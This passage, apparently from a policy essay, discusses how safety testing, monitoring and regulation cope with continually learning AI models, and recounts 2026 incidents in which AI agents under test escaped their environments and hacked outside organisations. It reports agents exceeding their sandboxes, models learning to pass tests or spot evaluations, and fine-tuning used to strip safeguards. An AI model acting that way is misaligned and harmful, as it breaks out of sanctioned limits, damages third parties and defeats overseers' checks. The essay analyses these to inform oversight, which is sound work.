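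The Oxford researchers also propose keeping a model's safety behaviour in stable parts and letting only other parts learn. Low-rank adapters leave a model's main weights unchanged, but that alone doesn't protect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes how Lermen and Rogers-Smith used such adapters to cheaply remove the safeguards from Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights.

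Keeping safeguards outside the model looks more promising. Chan suggests classifiers, programs that check requests and answers while the model is in use. The learning model can't overwrite a classifier that doesn't learn with it. Some classifiers that need little compute read the model's internal activity instead of its text, and these would probably need regular recalibration as the model changed. Classifiers work best on harm that is visible in a single exchange, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. They would have more trouble with a purchasing system that had slowly learned to mislead suppliers. Chan doesn't think classifiers are sufficient even for today's models.

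The monthly or quarterly inspections that Patel prefers fit a changing model much better than a single check before release. But at Cursor's pace, a model would go through about 140 updates between monthly inspections and more than 400 between quarterly ones. Under the quarterly schedule, a fault that appeared at a random moment would go unnoticed for an average of six weeks. If each update were a round, the agent whose safety collapsed at round 60 would have reached that point in less than two weeks, so the collapse could happen between inspections on either schedule.

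Chan and the Oxford researchers both warn that if testing becomes much more frequent, a model that learns from its exchanges with testers may learn to pass the tests. Testers can prevent this by testing only a frozen copy. But a developer who keeps releasing whichever update scores best will still slowly select for good scores, whatever produces them. Chan mentions metamorphic testing, which may resist this better. It checks that a model's behaviour stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. With CodeBot, this would mean making the same dangerous request in a tester's formal prose and in an irritated programmer's shorthand. If the answers differ, the ordinary test results are unreliable.

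The most ambitious proposal is to look inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after each update that those features still worked. The Oxford researchers imagine monitoring 50 features, which would take far less effort than testing vast numbers of prompts and might reveal decay before the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic's audit gives the idea some support, since reading internal states can reveal a suspicion that a model never puts into words. But interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has mostly described models that are not being updated. After a million updates, a feature might have moved, split or stopped affecting the answer, and researchers have no mature method for tracking it. The proposal is still a research programme, and nobody could yet write it into a safety requirement.

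### Rules now or rules later

Patel concludes that governments shouldn't commit to a safety regime yet. Most proposals focus on the moment between training and release, which he thinks will stop being meaningful. He says nobody knows what kind of technology AI will be in a year, let alone ten, so a law passed now could lock in checks that are outdated or even counterproductive. He has a point about false confidence, because a certificate for a model that has since changed could be worse than none if hospitals and banks relied on it.

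In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) agrees with much of the diagnosis but wants lawmakers to plan now for models that change. He points out that the problem goes beyond testing. Some rules decide which models to cover by how much computing went into training them, which is a less useful measure for a model that gains abilities in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent unknowingly teaches it to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but knows the least about how to prevent it.

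He doesn't claim to have the answer, and his open questions partly support Patel's caution. Learning models might run on AI companies' computers, where one inspector could reach them all, or on users' own machines. It may or may not be possible to permit some kinds of learning and forbid others. Constantly monitoring individual copies could also seriously invade privacy, especially if, as in one of Chan's scenarios, half the world's adults have an assistant that is always learning about their lives.

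Goemans and colleagues would keep the tests before release and add other safeguards, including monitoring after release and rules for companies that build or host AI systems. This may be safer while leading models still have frozen weights, since the old tests still work on them.

Patel's argument is strongest against laws that focus only on a model's release. It is weaker against rules in general, because his own inspections would need somebody with a legal right to carry them out. A law could avoid guessing which technology will win by providing that a test result covers only the weights tested, and lapses after a set period or once the model has changed by more than a set amount. A developer with a frozen model would have little extra to do, while one whose model learned every day would have to keep testing. Regulators could leave the amount to a technical standard and revise it as the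 science improved. Legislators could create the power to set the amount before anyone knows what it should be. Judging by the earlier example, creating that power would take about three and a half years.

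## Would society act on a warning in time?

The three and a half years in that example are an assumption about how legislators work. In 2026 companies and governments had real warnings, when AI agents from several laboratories got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. How companies and governments responded bears on an older argument about whether gradual progress is safer than a sudden jump.

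### The case for gradual progress

Engineers can run experiments only on systems that exist. If AI improves step by step, they can study a system slightly weaker than a dangerous one, see what goes wrong and fix it before building the next one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, in which two outsiders reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, adds that each generation of models could help make the next safe, as long as the gap between them stays small.

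Governments tend to make rules in response to events, and then need time to draft, approve and apply them. The essay therefore argues that an extra month after very powerful systems appear is worth more than an extra month before. This matters for proposals to pause AI development now, because one reader estimated that a six-month pause today would shorten the later transition by about three months, as chips would keep improving during the pause and AI would partly catch up afterwards. If so, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during the transition is worth less than two months now. Another reader guessed that, for safety research, a month during the transition is worth ten months now.

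Damage can also persuade people who are unmoved by arguments. Someone who dismisses forecasts of rogue AI may reconsider when a weak system breaks into the local hospital, and society could still recover from harm on that scale. On this view, the leading companies could then agree to slow down together. According to the essay, one of the main points of disagreement is whether a demonstration would be enough to bring this about.

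Some readers objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's strategy, but it matters less if Reed is right that models have to learn most work on the job. Progress would then be slow whatever the companies want.

### Why small steps may be no safer

Before the first atomic test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had physicists examine fears of a catastrophe before it started up the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. In both cases it was obvious when to check, because there was a single moment after which it would be too late. A gradual takeoff may have no such moment. Each new model is only a little more capable than the last one, which did no great harm, so nobody feels obliged to ask whether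 this one could cause a catastrophe.

Small risks add up, though. If AI reaches some dangerous level in 100 steps, each with a 0.5 percent chance of disaster, the total chance is about 39 percent. No government would knowingly take that risk in a single leap, but it might approve every one of the steps. If engineers learned enough from each step to make the next one 5 percent less risky, the total would fall to just under 10 percent, so the safety of gradual progress depends on what people do between steps.

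Organizations that use AI may do little about a warning, because each failure will look small beside the benefits. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital group $50 million a year and then causes an accident that costs $2 million. The group would be right to keep the system if it considered only its own costs and benefits, and it would probably make the same decision after another accident the next year. That calculation leaves out the chance that the accident was an early form of something much worse, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

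Extra time also helps only if people know how to use it. If researchers have no idea how to make a certain kind of system safe, another two years may just bring newer generations of it. Preparations can go out of date too, because a slow takeoff could change jobs, governments and the AI industry so much that a regulator designed at the start would no longer suit the industry.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

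On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, said that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The models were running with reduced safeguards because they were in a test that should have kept them isolated. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had failed to notice an attack lasting days.

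Other companies then checked their own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and searched the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The company reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

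More cases followed over the next two months. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents at Google and at Meta, which announced its own on 5 August. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The table lists the incidents with known dates in chronological order.

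| Developer and target | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Google, three companies | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal made an inquiry |
| OpenAI, early probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | Partly in August, more fully in September | OpenAI's incident report, then an independent researcher |
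| OpenAI, an Australian health statistics site | 18 June | 24 September | The prime minister announced it and complained of the delay |
| OpenAI, the main breach of Hugging Face | July | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | Hugging Face detected it |

Only the incident that the victim detected became public within days. Each of the others took three months or more. The sample is small and probably biased, since it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. Reuters reports that outside researchers discovered several of OpenAI's cases before the company acknowledged them. In one, involving the software library RubyGems, OpenAI's employees learned of their models' role only after an AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had worked it out, according to two people familiar with the matter.

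Reed expects deployment to make AI visible because many people will work alongside it. But these agents were being tested, not working for customers, and security staff, journalists, volunteers and the companies themselves discovered them. Outsiders can notice an agent that leaves a laboratory, but only if they are looking for it.

### How the two sides fared

At first, events fit the case for gradual progress quite well. The systems involved were weak enough that the damage was limited. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and the Australian site held only aggregate figures. Anthropic also responded quickly to OpenAI's announcement. It started its review two days later and stopped all its hacking tests that same day.

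Anthropic also saw some sign of the step-by-step improvement that gradualists hope for. The oldest of its three models kept going after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. The company warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It is also unclear here whether newer Claude models behave better or are better at spotting tests.

Even without a new law, companies slowed down. Kahn (2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic had temporarily paused some training. OpenAI halted development of its models in July and again on 26 September, according to Condon (2026). The second halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several federal websites. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Two days later it delayed a new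 model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for the industry to slow down.

This is more than sceptics might have predicted, but each company decided for itself when to stop and start again, whereas the gradualists' case relies on a joint slowdown. OpenAI's second pause seems not to have delayed it for long, since Epoch AI was reporting results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

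The evidence on scrutiny supports the critics. Anthropic had evidence of its incidents in its files for roughly three months, but found them within about a day once it looked. OpenAI has admitted that, in hindsight, "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner. It had ten weeks of warning between the probing on 13 May and its announcement on 21 July, and didn't use it. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the May activity could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, although neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the two were connected. Even if they weren't, a company that had investigated the May activity would probably have looked harder at its other tests.

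Each failure also had a ready explanation that made it look minor. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. These explanations may well be correct. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, Altman was in Washington to argue for a quick release of the company's latest model, which had just taken part in the hack. President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, and in September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China.

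However, public concern grew as the disclosures piled up, which is evidence against the critics' view that people get used to small failures. By September the incidents had become a campaign issue for groups with little else in common. The number of incidents seems to have mattered more than the harm done by any one of them.

### An order takes hours and a law takes years

The fastest official response of the year was unrelated to these incidents and came before any of them was public. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the department was probably using export rules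 that let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without consulting the public. The department had used the same method to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The government was worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor weaknesses, which officials already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned from 1 July. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and that the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

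Officials could act so quickly because a suitable power already existed and only one company, Anthropic, had to obey. Anthropic ran the models on its own computers, so it could turn them off. The government had two models switched off over a disputed weakness. But by 12 June, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all intruded on other organisations. Those intrusions went unreported, and nothing published since suggests that officials knew about them.

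European law took far longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, more than five years later. That overstates the delay in one respect, because the original proposal had no rules for such models and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. Counting from that release, Europe took three years and eight months, close to the three and a half years in the earlier example.

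By luck, the Commission's powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds that they broke the rules, it can fine them up to 3 percent of their annual sales.

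So even with the law in place, Europe took about five months after a public warning to come close to opening an investigation. The AI Act may also not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

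The US Congress had passed nothing by early December. A bill introduced on 3 September, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House.

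Stronger proposals came late in the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, still only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

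Placing evaluators inside companies could provide warnings that approving releases would not. A licence that applied only to a model's release would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were in a test. An official with access to the test records might have noticed something in May.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act one year after OpenAI's announcement, which would be quick for such an ambitious bill, most of its measures would start in January 2029, two and a half years after the warning. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Even if that AI arrived a year later than forecast, it would come before most of the rules took effect.

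Officials can act quickly when they have a suitable power, know what is happening and want to use it. The June order alone would suggest that society can respond within hours and that almost any warning is long enough, while Congress's record alone would suggest that several years of warning may not be enough. In September the American government had the same power as in June and a much longer list of incidents, but it did not want to use that power.

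An emergency order works against one company's newest model, but it would also be much less effective against 500 firms whose systems each learn a little more every month. There would be no obvious model to switch off, and inspections would have to go on for years. A law is therefore most needed when AI grows gradually across the economy, which hopeful writers regard as the safer kind of growth.

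Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Campaigners had asked the Senate in mid-September for compulsory independent audits, so this part of the response might take about three and a half months. But an administration can withdraw such a demand as quickly as it made it.

### Reliance on AI and the cost of stopping

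The order in June covered Anthropic's two newest models, so few customers could have become dependent on them. The same order would be much harder to give if hospitals, banks and ministries had been using a model for years.

Suppose that switching off a model for a month would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. A shutdown that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 0.01 percentage points. If firms have come to rely on the model and the shutdown costs $100 billion, it has to lower the chance by at least one percentage point. The danger is the same in both cases, but officials need evidence of a risk reduction 100 times as large to justify the more expensive shutdown, and they will probably get that evidence later, if at all.

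Dependence on AI is a particular problem for the hopeful view that learning through deployment would give society time to act. If models learn only on the job, they can become dangerous only after firms have given them a great deal of work. The deployment that produced the warning signs would also make them harder to act on. A model that had spent years learning how a firm operates would be especially hard to give up. An abrupt halt would hurt the economy even before most firms rely on AI, since Furman's estimate implies that the boom in building it already supports a fair number of American jobs.

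In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take the argument further by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do. Laws and elections are part of the answer, but these institutions have also always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government treats its people badly enough, they can strike, stop paying taxes or refuse to fight.

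Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI takes over this work, institutions will need people less and so have less reason to look after them. No AI has to rebel or deceive anyone for this to happen. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a ministry does the same because the AI is quicker and cheaper. Each decision is sensible by itself, but the effects can reinforce one another, for example if firms that earn most of their money from AI use it to influence legislation and public opinion. People could end up unable to change course even though they had watched every stage.

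If this argument is right, noticing a problem may not help, because people may have lost the means to act by the time they want to. Officials might also depend on the same AI systems to estimate the cost of a restriction and to draft the rules.

The weak point in Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose bargaining power as AI replaces workers is that the replacement would have to be nearly complete. A government that needs half as many workers still needs a very large number of them, and citizens have kept the vote in rich countries where strikes have become rare. In late 2026 AI had displaced few workers, so this loss of bargaining power had hardly begun. Their argument is about the end of a long transition, whereas the rising cost of a shutdown could matter much earlier.

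### Witnesses, victims and voters

Wide use also adds to the pressure to act, because more people see AI fail, more are harmed by it and more voters want something done. Cars are an encouraging precedent. By 1966, the United States depended on cars too much to give them up, and about 50,000 people a year were dying on its roads. It could still make cars safer, and that year it passed its first national law on vehicle safety. But the law came nearly 60 years after Ford began selling the Model T.

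The reaction in 2026 was much quicker, and it was broad. On 16 September a coalition wrote to the leaders of the Senate. It asked for binding federal safety standards and asked Congress not to override stronger state laws. The signatories included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), AI safety organisations, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Their letter cites the summer's incidents and the accounts of several whistleblowers (ARI, 2026). None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

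Individual politicians and lawyers acted too. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported that the Republican senator had begun his own inquiry amid anger at AI companies from both parties. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that at the end of September a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, arguing that the company was responsible for what its agents did. A court case may take years, but it can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator yet has the power to demand.

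People who rely on AI will not all want the same rules. A hospital whose scheduling system has failed will probably ask for reliability standards, compensation and a guarantee of continued service. These demands are reasonable, but guaranteeing service would make an emergency shutdown harder. The workers whose anger Merchant describes want better conditions. Many voters can therefore push for rules and get a lot of regulation that does little about the dangers AI safety researchers worry about most.

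Victims may also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Hugging Face detected the July attack, made it public and reported it to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. By mid-September, Hugging Face had agreed to be taken over by the chipmaker Nvidia.
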